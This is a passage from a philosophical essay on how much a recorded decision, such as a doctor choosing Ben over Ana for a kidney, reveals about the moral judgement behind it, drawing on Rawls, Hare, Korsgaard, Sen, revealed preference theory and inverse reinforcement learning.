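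Most of these conditions are meant to raise the likelihood ratio by selecting judgements that are more likely to be correct. Rawls had a different reason for excluding judgements made by consciously applying principles. He wanted to use considered judgements to test principles, and a judgement reached by applying a principle cannot test that principle independently. If the doctor chose Ben by using a formula based on waiting time, that choice is no more evidence that waiting time should count than the choice of a doctor trained to count it. It may still be good evidence about Ana and Ben for anyone who already accepts that standard.

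### Real cases and missing reasons

Rawls's procedure excluded judgements about hypothetical cases, which matters for decisions like the doctor's. He wanted judgements about familiar problems, which people had had a chance to think about, so verdicts about runaway trolleys would not have qualified.

This rule has a drawback that Rawls did not discuss. People can easily be impartial about who should get an imaginary kidney, but someone who has to allocate a real one may have a friend on the list or a complaint to fear. Requiring real cases therefore makes it harder to find judges with nothing at stake. People can meet both requirements, but mainly when they are choosing between strangers and are safe from reprisals, as judges in court are supposed to be. Most of the decisions people make about their own lives would not qualify.

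A considered judgement also contains no reasons. According to Rawls, it has roughly this form: since these are the facts of the case and these are the interests in conflict, this interest is to be preferred to those. The theorist's job is to find a principle that would yield that preference.

So the doctor's failure to give reasons does not disqualify the decision. But "Ben over Ana" also leaves out the facts of the case and how the doctor decided. Rawls could have used the unexplained decision if the hospital had kept both medical files and a record showing that the doctor studied them calmly, heard from both patients and knew neither of them. A bare decision may therefore be a considered judgement, but nobody can justifiably treat it as one without knowing the conditions in which the doctor made it.

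### From judgements to principles

Once we have considered judgements, we look for what Rawls called an explication of them. This is a set of principles that any competent person could consciously apply to the same cases and reach the same verdicts. Suppose that competent doctors have made 200 considered choices between transplant patients. The principle "treat the more urgent patient first" might match 170 of them, and adding "unless the transplant would probably fail" might raise that to 195. We could match the other five by inventing a separate principle for each, but Rawls thought we would gain nothing by doing so.

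An explication does not try to explain what caused the judgements. Rawls cared whether they led to a reasonable method for settling conflicts, not whether they came from a perception of moral qualities or from emotions instilled by upbringing. This would be a quick answer to Singer's later argument from causes, but Rawls could not ignore causes altogether. He excluded judgements made out of fear or partiality because of how these affect people.

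Rawls then gave four tests of whether a principle is justifiable. A principle should explicate the considered judgements of many competent judges about many kinds of case, so that individual quirks tend to cancel out. Competent judges should be inclined to accept it after discussing it freely. It should also help with disputed cases by giving results that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls compared this to a scientific theory's ability to predict facts not yet known.

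The last test is whether people still accept a principle when it conflicts with some of their considered judgements. Rawls observed that people often blame others for characteristics those others could not have chosen to change. They frequently withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with the principle against blaming people for what they could not have helped. Similarly, doctors might rank patients lower for missing appointments, and then learn that most of these patients had no way of getting to the hospital. If the doctors decide that their rankings were unfair, they have revised their judgements to fit the principle.

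Considered judgements therefore count as evidence, but a good enough principle can outweigh them. Rawls thought it desirable, but not essential, to explain why an outweighed judgement was mistaken, for example by finding a false belief or a narrow bias behind it. Without such an explanation, people might throw out whichever judgements are inconvenient. Rawls partly guarded against this by letting only principles that had passed the other tests override judgements.

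One of the principles Rawls later proposed would make any log harder to interpret. He thought that if several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, we should choose between them by an impartial but arbitrary method, such as seeing who draws the highest card. If Ana and Ben had equal claims to the kidney and the doctor chose Ben by drawing cards, the choice was right. But anyone who then searched Ben's file for what made him the stronger candidate would find nothing, because the two claims were equal.

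Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects to Rawls's condition that competent judges decide similar cases in the same way. The condition makes agreement part of the definition of a considered judgement, so a procedure that starts from considered judgements will mostly justify what people already accept. The objection is a good one. Suppose that a hundred years ago one competent doctor saw that poor patients had as strong a claim to treatment as rich ones, and her colleagues did not. Even if her judgement met every other condition, Rawls would have had to exclude it. It would be better to include it and treat her colleagues' disagreement as separate evidence against it.

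### What changed in 1971

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which made reflective equilibrium famous, defines a considered judgement as one that a person makes with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this means being reasonably well informed, not being scared or upset, and not standing to gain or lose from the result. Rawls also let people discard judgements they made hesitantly or had little confidence in.

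This shorter list keeps much of the earlier one but drops the panel of competent judges and the requirement that they agree. In a passage quoted in Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wrote that for the purposes of his book only the views of the reader and the author counted, and that other people's opinions served "only to clear our own heads". Philosophers who use the method also rely heavily on imaginary cases. Rawls also now wanted principles that would lead people to make their judgements "with their supporting reasons". An unexplained preference was exactly the kind of data he was looking for in 1951, but by 1971 it would have been only part of what he wanted to account for.

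People can look for a narrow or a wide equilibrium. Suppose that nearly all the doctor's past choices fit "urgent patients first", but choosing Ben does not. To reach a narrow equilibrium, the doctor makes the principle and the judgements consistent, perhaps by keeping the principle and giving up the judgement about Ben. To reach a wide equilibrium, the doctor also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and any relevant psychology or social science, and might abandon "urgent patients first". Michael DePaul, a philosopher who defends a radical version of the method, allows that someone could end up with a completely different moral outlook, as people sometimes do after reading Marx or Nietzsche.

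Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added an independence constraint. The background theories that support a principle must not themselves rest on the judgements that the principle is supposed to fit. Suppose the doctor defends choosing Ben with the principle that friends have special claims, and defends that principle with a theory of friendship. If the doctor believes the theory only because choosing Ben seemed right, the theory adds no support, since the doctor has counted the same judgement twice.

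### The dispute over filters

Some philosophers think Rawls excluded too many moral judgements. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions, as philosophical theories are, and that a philosopher should try to bring all these opinions into equilibrium. A philosopher who leaves out something they can't help believing when they aren't doing philosophy has not reached equilibrium.

Rawls's confidence constraint, which excludes hesitant judgements, has attracted particular criticism. Joseph Raz points out that if we are unsure of a judgement, we will probably give it up during reflection anyway, so there is no need to exclude it at the start. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels some attraction to equality and liberty, without much confidence. If this person has to discard every hesitant judgement, they lose the ones that might have changed their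 mind.

Knight gives an example with two principles, P and Q, that give different verdicts on ten cases. Someone is completely certain of Q's verdict in one case and leans weakly towards P's in the other nine. If we count only the confident judgement, we will favour Q, even though P fits the person's judgements better in nine of the ten cases. Knight concludes that we should count all the judgements as evidence and weigh them.

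Several weak judgements can together outweigh a confident one. Suppose that each of nine weak leanings towards principle P is 1.3 times as probable if P is correct as if Q is. If the leanings are independent, together they favour P by a factor of 1.3⁹, or about 10.6, which slightly outweighs a confident judgement that favours Q by a factor of 10. One person's leanings are seldom independent, since a single prejudice could produce all nine, and they would then count for much less. But this is a reason to look for a common source behind any set of judgements, weak or confident.

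Other critics think Rawls's filters let in too much. Someone calm, informed and disinterested could be certain that killing people at random is morally required. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that this would count as a considered judgement, and they favour an epistemic constraint, which would exclude judgements the person has no justification for holding. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that we cannot say which judgements are justified until we have considered all the relevant theories, and that deciding beforehand would assume the answers. Many of them also reject a milder constraint, which would exclude only judgements that are logically inconsistent or rest on factual mistakes, although Knight accepts it.

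This is a reasonable reply for someone who is working out their own moral views and has time to do it. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide now how much to trust another person. If a doctor sincerely thought that kidneys should go to patients at random, regardless of whether the transplant would work, a hospital could ignore that opinion without waiting for the doctor to reach equilibrium. The hospital would have to rely on its own moral views to do so, and those could be wrong, but it has no others.

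Kelly and McGrath also question the rule against judging when one has something to gain. A person of colour obviously stands to gain if discrimination by skin colour is wrong, so the rule might exclude her judgement that it is. Edward replies that she can start from similar judgements in which she has less at stake, for instance that a university was wrong to fire a man for having a tattoo when the tattoo had no bearing on his job. A principle general enough to explain that judgement will also condemn discrimination by skin colour.

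Edward's solution works if there is a similar case. It also suggests checking the doctor's judgement against their choices between strangers whose medical files resemble Ana's and Ben's. If the doctor consistently chose the one who resembled Ben, the friendship matters less. But the solution has a drawback under Rawls's account of the competent judge, who should know the competing interests from experience if possible. The people who know most about being passed over for a kidney are patients on the waiting list, and they all have something to gain.

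### Brandt's objection

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, thought that none of these filters would save the method. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's beliefs more coherent, but coherence is no sign of truth unless some of the beliefs are credible to begin with. Brandt saw no reason why a firm moral conviction should be more credible than fiction, and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?"

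The arithmetic supports him on one point, that coherence can strengthen evidence only if the evidence has some weight to begin with. If nine independent but not very reliable witnesses all describe the same car, their agreement is better evidence than any one report. But if each would have described that car whether or not it was there, every likelihood ratio is 1, and so is their product, which means the agreement is no evidence at all. Baumberger and Brun, who defend the method, accept that enough of a person's final commitments must have some credibility that does not come from fitting together.

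Knight argues that moral beliefs do have some evidential weight. We cannot be certain that subjectivism is false, and on the form of subjectivism he has in mind, believing a moral claim helps to make it true. So someone's believing a claim makes it at least a little more probable. This argument is correct, but it establishes very little. If a stranger thinks there is a 1% chance that a doctor's believing an act is right makes it right, and otherwise treats the belief as worthless evidence, learning of the belief should raise the stranger's probability that the act is right from 0.5 to 0.505. Learning that another observer believes the opposite would bring it back down.

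Knight's better argument is that removing distortions from our judgements may take us closer to the truth. But removing distortions helps only if the judgements were responding to the truth in the first place, because it can't create that connection where there was none.

Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Justification without Intuitions*, argues that people hold considered judgements on the basis of beliefs about how reliable those judgements are. He suggests that the judgements' initial credibility might come from these beliefs. The doctor might think, "I was rested, I had read everything and I knew neither patient, so I was probably right." We have plenty of evidence that tired or badly informed people make more mistakes about test results and prognoses, so the filters do make the doctor's judgement more credible so far as it depends on such things. We have no comparable evidence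 that being calm and informed leads people to the correct view of how much waiting time should count, and Brandt's objection still stands on that question.

Filtering can also let through judgements that depend on how a problem is presented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The philosophers could have been calm, well informed and disinterested, so Rawls's 1971 conditions would not have excluded these answers. His 1951 requirement that judgements be stable might have, since a verdict that depends on which case came first will tend to change from one occasion to another. Agreement is a bad entry requirement for the reason Alican gives, but checking for it is a good way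 to find this kind of error. For example, we could give a doctor the same pair of files in both orders and put less trust in the choice if it changed.

Stability does not help when everyone has the same prejudice. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare complained that an equilibrium might be only a balance between forces that prejudice had produced. Knight replies that people who use the method properly must study views from other societies and seek out experiences that could correct their biases. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Knight admits that some prejudices would survive even this. This is also a lot to ask, and a stranger looking at someone else's decision will rarely know whether that person did any of it.

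Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium say that it can accommodate all such discoveries, because psychology is among the things a person should consider. Singer thinks that a method that accommodates so much is close to vacuous. His objection has some force when the method is used to assess evidence, because it allows the doctor to discount a judgement after learning that friendship may have influenced it, but does not specify by how much.

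### Sincere, considered and endorsed

A person's "real" moral judgement may mean any of three things. A sincere judgement is one the person actually holds. A considered judgement is one that meets conditions like Rawls's. A reflectively endorsed judgement is one the person still accepts after examining its grounds, its causes and the alternatives.

A person can sincerely hold a judgement that is neither considered nor endorsed. A considered judgement can fail to survive reflection, as Rawls assumes in his last test of a principle. People also sometimes endorse judgements that were not considered at first. For example, a nurse might shout in anger that giving the kidney to Ben was unfair, then go over the case calmly a week later and still think so.

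Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives the best-known account of endorsement. She begins with the fact that people can step back from their impulses. Once I notice a strong desire to do something, I can ask whether it is really a reason to act. On her view, to call the desire a reason is to say that it survives this scrutiny.

She finds an earlier version of the idea in David Hume, who thought that morality rests on feelings of approval and disapproval. Hume held that we can ask whether these feelings are good to have, but not whether they are true. He thought they were good to have, partly because they contribute to our happiness and partly because, when we learn that they come from sympathy with other people, we approve of that too.

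Korsgaard thinks that Hume stopped too early, and she illustrates this with a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will among his papers that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could secretly destroy it. The thought fills her with disapproval, but she has read Hume and believes that she disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts usually do harm, whereas this one would do good. She may still feel too guilty to go through with it, but if she could cure herself of the guilt, she would. Her disapproval is sincere and may be strong, but she does not endorse it.

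The lawyer might conclude that she should do whatever is most useful. But she can ask whether this new inclination really gives her a reason, just as she asked about the old one. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that people must ask this about each motive they might act on, and answer it by asking whether they could will acting on that motive as a law. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why someone who steps back in this way has to decide anything, and could not just watch what they do without endorsing or rejecting it. The doctor could notice a wish to help Ben and act on it without ever taking a view of it, so that there would be a decision but no endorsement to discover.

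To apply Korsgaard's test, we also have to know why the doctor chose Ben. The doctor might be willing for every doctor to favour the patient who is getting worse faster, but not for every doctor to favour friends, so whether the doctor would endorse the choice depends on the reason for it. In his 1951 procedure, Rawls could accept a preference without reasons, provided he knew the facts and the conditions.

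Passing the test does not show that a judgement is true, and Korsgaard does not claim that it does. The lawyer could reflect at length, decide that the benefit to medical research justifies destroying the will, and be wrong. T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that someone can seek reflective equilibrium conscientiously and with good information, yet not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. Endorsement is extra evidence only when people are more likely to endorse right judgements than wrong ones. Suppose the doctor reviews past choices and stands by 90% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Learning that the doctor still endorses the choice of Ben then doubles the odds that it was right. If the doctor stands by every past choice, learning of the endorsement does not change the odds.

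## What does a decision alone show about the judgement behind it?

R. M. Hare (1952) says at the start of *The Language of Morals* that the surest way to learn someone's moral principles is to study what they do. People may profess principles in conversation and ignore them in practice. Their choices show which ones they really believe in, provided they know the relevant facts when they choose.

Nearly every doctor would tell an ethics committee that friends deserve no special treatment, even doctors who think they do, so saying this is weak evidence of what a doctor thinks. Passing over a friend in favour of a stranger is much stronger evidence, because few doctors would do it unless they thought the stranger had the better claim.

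### Decisions of principle

Hare also argues that choices are connected with principles. He imagines a man who can foresee every effect of every action open to him, but has never formed or learned any principles. The man can still choose. If someone asks him why he chose as he did, he might say that he just felt like it and might choose differently next time. Hare is willing to call such a choice arbitrary. But if the man instead names the effects he was seeking or avoiding, Hare argues, he has begun to act on the principle that people should choose effects of that kind. Hare calls this a decision of principle, and thinks every decision is one to some extent unless it is completely arbitrary.

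People can make such decisions without being able to state the principle. Trappers know where to set a trap but often can't explain why. A learner driver who always signals before stopping will keep both hands on the wheel when a child runs into the road, and will accept from then on that steering comes before signalling in an emergency. A doctor who chose Ben because he was getting worse faster has begun to act on the principle that such patients come first, even if the doctor has never put it into words.

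This is a good reason not to dismiss a decision just because the person who made it cannot defend it. But it does not let a stranger work out which principle, if any, the doctor was acting on. A man could make the same choice on a whim or for a reason, and in Hare's example we learn which it was from his answer to the question "Why?". Hare adds that someone who acts on a principle need not adopt it permanently. Even a doctor who favoured Ben for being a friend might not favour the next friend.

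### From judgement to action

Hare thought that moral judgements guide action much as commands do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who sincerely agrees that they ought to do something has an overriding desire to do it, which amounts to an intention if the act seems practicable. If he was right, a doctor who sincerely judged that Ana ought to have the kidney would have tried to give it to her, so we could rule out that judgement from the log, as long as nothing forced the doctor's decision.

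The obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they think they ought to do, as Huckleberry Finn does when he can't bring himself to turn in a runaway slave. Hare first replied that such people are either psychologically unable to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later accepted that the explanation varies from case to case, and that a person may sometimes be divided against themselves, as Plato believed.

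The reply about a weakened "ought" protects Hare's theory, but it implausibly implies that conduct can hardly ever conflict with a moral judgement, because a judgement that conflicts with conduct no longer counts as fully moral. If the doctor lay awake for a week, convinced of having cheated Ana, it would be odd to deny that the doctor thought she should have had the kidney. It is more plausible that a sincere moral judgement usually provides some motivation, which friendship or fear can outweigh. The choice of Ben is then evidence, but not proof, that the doctor did not think Ana had the stronger claim.

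Even Hare's thesis only supports an inference from judgement to action, not the reverse. In a later book he described a creditor who could send his debtor to prison. Hare thought that if the creditor simply decides to do it, there may be nothing to say to him. But if he claims that he *ought* to do it, he commits himself to a principle that would let his own creditors imprison him. The doctor could likewise have decided "I'll give it to Ben" without judging who ought to have it.

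Some philosophers go further and treat conduct as part of what believing something is. On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act, think and feel as one would expect of a person who believes it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a philosopher who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but who is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to say simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent, or simply that she doesn't. A doctor who says that friendship shouldn't count but keeps deciding in favour of friends might be in a similar state.

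This account gives more weight to conduct in general but less to any single act. Whether the doctor believed that Ben should have the kidney would depend on a whole pattern, including any unease the doctor felt afterwards and what the doctor would have done if Ben had been a stranger. The log records one part of that pattern and what the doctor says is another, so the account gives no general reason to trust deeds over words.

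### One entry, several judgements

The entry "Ben over Ana" fits at least four accounts of what happened.

| What happened | Whose claim the doctor thought stronger | What the doctor would probably do if Ben were a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor acted on a judgement in Ben's favour. | Ben's | Choose Ben |
| The doctor judged the claims equal and picked one. | Neither | Choose either |
| The doctor acted from friendship, against their own judgement. | Ana's | Choose Ana |
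| The doctor misread Ana's test results and thought the transplant would fail. | Ben's | Choose Ben, unless someone pointed out the mistake |

A doctor who misread the test results still judged that Ben should have the kidney, so a stranger who inferred this verdict from the log would be correct. But the stranger might be mistaken if they then inferred the doctor's principles from the verdict, because the doctor may have cared most about the things that favoured Ana.

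These accounts need not be equally probable. A stranger might start out thinking it 40% likely that the doctor judged Ben's claim stronger, 40% likely that the doctor judged Ana's stronger, and 20% likely that the doctor judged them equal. Mistakes aside, if the doctor always follows their own judgement and tosses a coin when the claims seem equal, the log raises the first probability from 40% to 80%.

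A different doctor might settle every tie in favour of a friend, and give in to friendship half the time when the other patient's claim seems stronger. Given the same entry, there is only a 50% chance that this doctor judged Ben's claim stronger, and a 25% chance that the doctor thought Ana should have had the kidney. The entry "Ana over Ben" would have been conclusive, because this doctor would never choose Ana without judging her claim stronger. How much a choice shows therefore depends on how the person turns judgements into choices, which the log does not record.

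### Revealed preference

Economists have tried for decades to infer people's preferences from their choices. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) recounts how Paul Samuelson started the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Samuelson wanted economics to rely on observable choices instead of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure.

Economists using the theory check whether a person's choices are consistent. A doctor with a single fixed ranking who chooses Ben over Ana, and Ana over a third patient, Carl, should not choose Carl over Ben. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices that pass tests of this kind. The function gives each option a number, and the person always chooses the available option with the highest number. Samuelson had set out to eliminate utility, but his successors derived it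 from choices, and economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed.

The method can show almost nothing from a single choice, since one choice cannot be inconsistent with itself. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) explains why the economist Murray Rothbard preferred to speak of "demonstrated" preference. A choice demonstrates what someone preferred in that act. To treat it as revealing a lasting preference, economists must also assume that the person's preferences stay the same between choices.

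Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that people do not always choose what they prefer. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he discussed two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent out of a sense of obligation, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each prefers silence, when each would like the shortest sentence for himself. Sen thought that economists had been too quick to give up talking to people to find out what they want.

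In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you help someone because their suffering upsets you. You act from commitment if their suffering makes you no worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has no cause for complaint, since that is the one he has. But the first boy's complaint makes sense if he wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of politeness. If he had chosen first and taken the small apple, an observer could not have told whether he was being polite or preferred it.

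Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". He holds that preferences are a person's own rankings of the options, based on everything that matters to that person. He has pressed the common objection that nobody can infer such a ranking from a choice without knowing what the person believed. In an example Beck discusses, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado and eats a whole spoonful. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next.

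Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe their options properly. On her account, as Beck sets it out, a feature belongs in the description of an option if the person would sometimes choose differently depending on whether they believed it was present. If someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, an economist can describe them as preferring coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting, even if they never thought of such a detailed ranking. Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, adds that the best explanation of a choice often involves something less detailed, such as a liking for one aspect of an option. Beck replies that asking which features would change someone's choice amounts to asking what motivates them.

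The kidney decision shows why Beck's reply is convincing. The choice in the log could be described as one of a more urgent patient over a less urgent one, or of a friend over someone the doctor didn't know. To know which description to use, an economist would have to know which difference would have changed the doctor's choice, and that is what the stranger is trying to find out. Even if Thoma's defence succeeded, it would be of little use here, because she aims to defend a technical term in economics. If "the doctor preferred Ben" means only that the doctor chooses Ben in such circumstances, it can be true whether the doctor thought the choice was right or wrong.

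### Why moral judgements are a hard case

Even a perfect ranking leaves out much of a moral verdict. A doctor who ranks Ben above Ana would choose Ben whether they thought choosing Ana would be wrong or permissible but slightly worse.

An observer also has to know which choices to look at. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes this point about integrity. We might judge whether someone values integrity by what they do when a promise becomes hard to keep or when telling the truth would be unkind, but we must already understand integrity to know that these are the revealing cases. Likewise, to tell from a log whether a doctor is impartial, an observer must already have a view about which differences between patients an impartial doctor may consider.

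*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is more optimistic, and concludes that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself", along with a measure of the remaining uncertainty. This is a reasonable aim in research on social preferences, where people typically play games with known payoffs, and researchers specify which motives they will consider and then estimate how much weight someone gives to each. In the doctor's case, nobody has specified the payoffs or the possible motives.

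A longer record would help, which is one attraction of surveys that ask people about many moral choices. But interpreting a long record requires an assumption about error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from repeated choices. These methods assume that people are trying to get what they value most. In a standard model from economics, choices look partly random to an observer because the observer cannot see everything the person is responding to. For a choice between two patients, the model gives

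P(Ben) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_B − V_A)/σ)),

where V_B and V_A are the values the doctor places on choosing Ben and Ana, and σ is the size of the influences that the observer cannot see. Suppose that the doctor chooses patients like Ben over patients like Ana 73% of the time. Then (V_B − V_A)/σ is about 1. A difference of 1 between the values with σ = 1 would produce this record, but so would a difference of 10 with σ = 10. The observer can't tell whether the doctor sees a slight difference between the patients and is seldom swayed by anything else, or sees a large difference and is often swayed.

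These methods can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The researchers could safely assume that most people were trying to get somewhere without too much trouble, but it is much less safe to assume that a doctor with a friend on the list was trying to help the patient with the stronger claim.

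### Separating goals from mistakes

An observer might hope to overcome these difficulties with enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this hope fails without further assumptions, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They represent a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number, according to how well it serves the person's goals. The planner p turns those goals into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases as well as their good sense. If π is the person's complete pattern of behaviour, then

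p(R) = π.

The observer knows the behaviour π and wants to find the goals R. But for any behaviour and any goals, some planner leads from those goals to that behaviour, because a planner can always produce π whatever goals it receives.

For instance, someone could claim that the doctor's only goal is to help people with red hair, and that the doctor is confused in a way that leads to exactly the choices in the log. More entries could not refute this, because confusion could explain them too.

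Scientists usually reject far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, a policy known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the person's behaviour could be:

- The person has no goals, and just behaves in this way.
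- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they always achieve it.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing what they do, and they always fail.

A programmer could turn a program for the person's behaviour into any of these explanations by adding a few instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour.

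Sensible explanations also have absurd twins. Take any goals R and planner p that fit the behaviour. Reverse the goals, so that whatever was best is now worst, and replace the planner with one, −p, that treats all goals as if they were reversed. The reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So if a fairly competent attempt to help the patients with the strongest claims would explain the doctor's choices, a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help those with the weakest claims would explain them just as well. The two explanations are also about equally simple.

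Armstrong and Mindermann give a more lifelike example of opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and infers from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and infers from his manner that he will win. Her call is rational either way. We could probably find out which is true by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave.

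Part of their argument is a conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because human biases are so intricate. But a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. If people's behaviour comes from goals and biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain those goals and biases, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. Occam's razor might therefore favour the truth, but only by a very small margin, since only a few symbols separate sensible goals from their opposites, and which version is shorter can depend on the programming language.

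Physicists can test rival laws by their predictions, but the rival explanations here agree about everything the doctor would ever do. The argument therefore doesn't raise the same problem for physics, even though someone could "explain" all of physics with a law stating that whatever happens, happens. The difference between the explanations of the doctor still matters to an observer who wants to know what the doctor judged, and not just to predict what the doctor will do.

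Later work has described the problem more precisely without removing it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out, for each of the models of behaviour that researchers most often use, how much about a person's goals remains undetermined and how far the person can depart from the model before the inferences go wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) deals with people whose impatience changes as a reward gets closer. Such a person might prefer £10 today to £11 tomorrow, but £11 in 31 days to £10 in 30. The paper concludes that their behaviour does not generally reveal enough about their goals to identify what would serve those goals best.

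To choose among the explanations, an observer has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People make them all the time, and often agree about one another's motives as a result. An observer of the doctor might assume that nobody wants the weakest claim to win for its own sake, and that people usually do what they think best unless something such as fear or affection gets in the way. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but not the four accounts in the table, because each of the four describes something ordinary people do.

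Assuming that people usually mean what they say would also help. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so without this assumption a determined sceptic could attribute the doctor's statement "I thought Ben needed it more" to the muddle too. With it, an observer can interpret the log using the doctor's words and check those words against the log. Hare was right that professing a principle is easy, but an observer who ignores what people say has to get the missing information elsewhere.

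Normative assumptions can also mislead. An observer who assumes that doctors have conventional moral views will interpret the choice of Ben as a judgement about medical need, or as a lapse, and may never consider that the doctor sincerely believes friends should come first.

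## What is lost when a decision is recorded without its context?

An observer could make fewer assumptions about the doctor if the log contained more. "Ben over Ana" leaves out three things that matter in different ways: facts that bear on who should have received the kidney, the options and reasons the doctor considered, and the conditions in which the doctor decided.

Suppose Ana had a fever that morning, so surgeons could not safely operate on her. Ben may then have been the right choice, although Ana would have been on any other day. The log is still good evidence about that morning, because the doctor took the fever into account. But it is poor evidence about anyone else, and if another doctor copied the decision a year later for two patients with similar files, the wrong one might get the kidney.

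The log also doesn't show what else the doctor could have done. Perhaps a second kidney that would suit Ana but not Ben was due the next day, so the doctor was only deciding who would wait a night. Choosing Ben would then express no view about whose claim was stronger. An extra option can even change whether an act is required. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine that people say a self-driving car in a narrow tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. In a wider tunnel, the car could instead scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and one pedestrian. They argue that swerving into the wall would then be more than morality demands, even if it did the least harm overall. If the record contained only the word "swerved", a reader could not tell which tunnel the car was in, and so could not tell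 whether the swerve was required.

The conditions of the decision also affect how likely the doctor was to recognise the stronger claim, though not which claim was stronger. The doctor may have had a quiet afternoon, or ten minutes at four in the morning with Ben's brother shouting in the corridor. If a doctor with an afternoon picks the patient with the stronger claim 90% of the time, and a doctor with ten minutes does so 60% of the time, the unhurried choice has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the hurried one a ratio of 1.5. A stranger who doesn't know which situation the doctor was in, and thinks the two equally likely, should use a ratio of 3, which is too low if the doctor had time and too high if not.

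### Holism about reasons

Even if the hospital had recorded every reason for choosing Ben, it might be a mistake to apply those reasons to the next patient. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of something that looks red to me. Normally, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. But if I think I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, not even an outweighed one. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but could be a reason to do it in protest against a law that intrudes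 on private life.

Holists distinguish reasons from the background conditions that allow them to be reasons. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it. A receptive audience enables the humour to be a reason, and an overly sombre mood makes it a stronger one. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it.

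Severe illness could work like this in the kidney case. If Ben is the sicker patient, that normally counts in favour of giving him the kidney, because he can't wait for another. But if he is so ill that he would probably die during the operation, his illness counts against it. So even if we knew the doctor chose Ben because he was sicker, we could not conclude that the sicker patient should get the next kidney.

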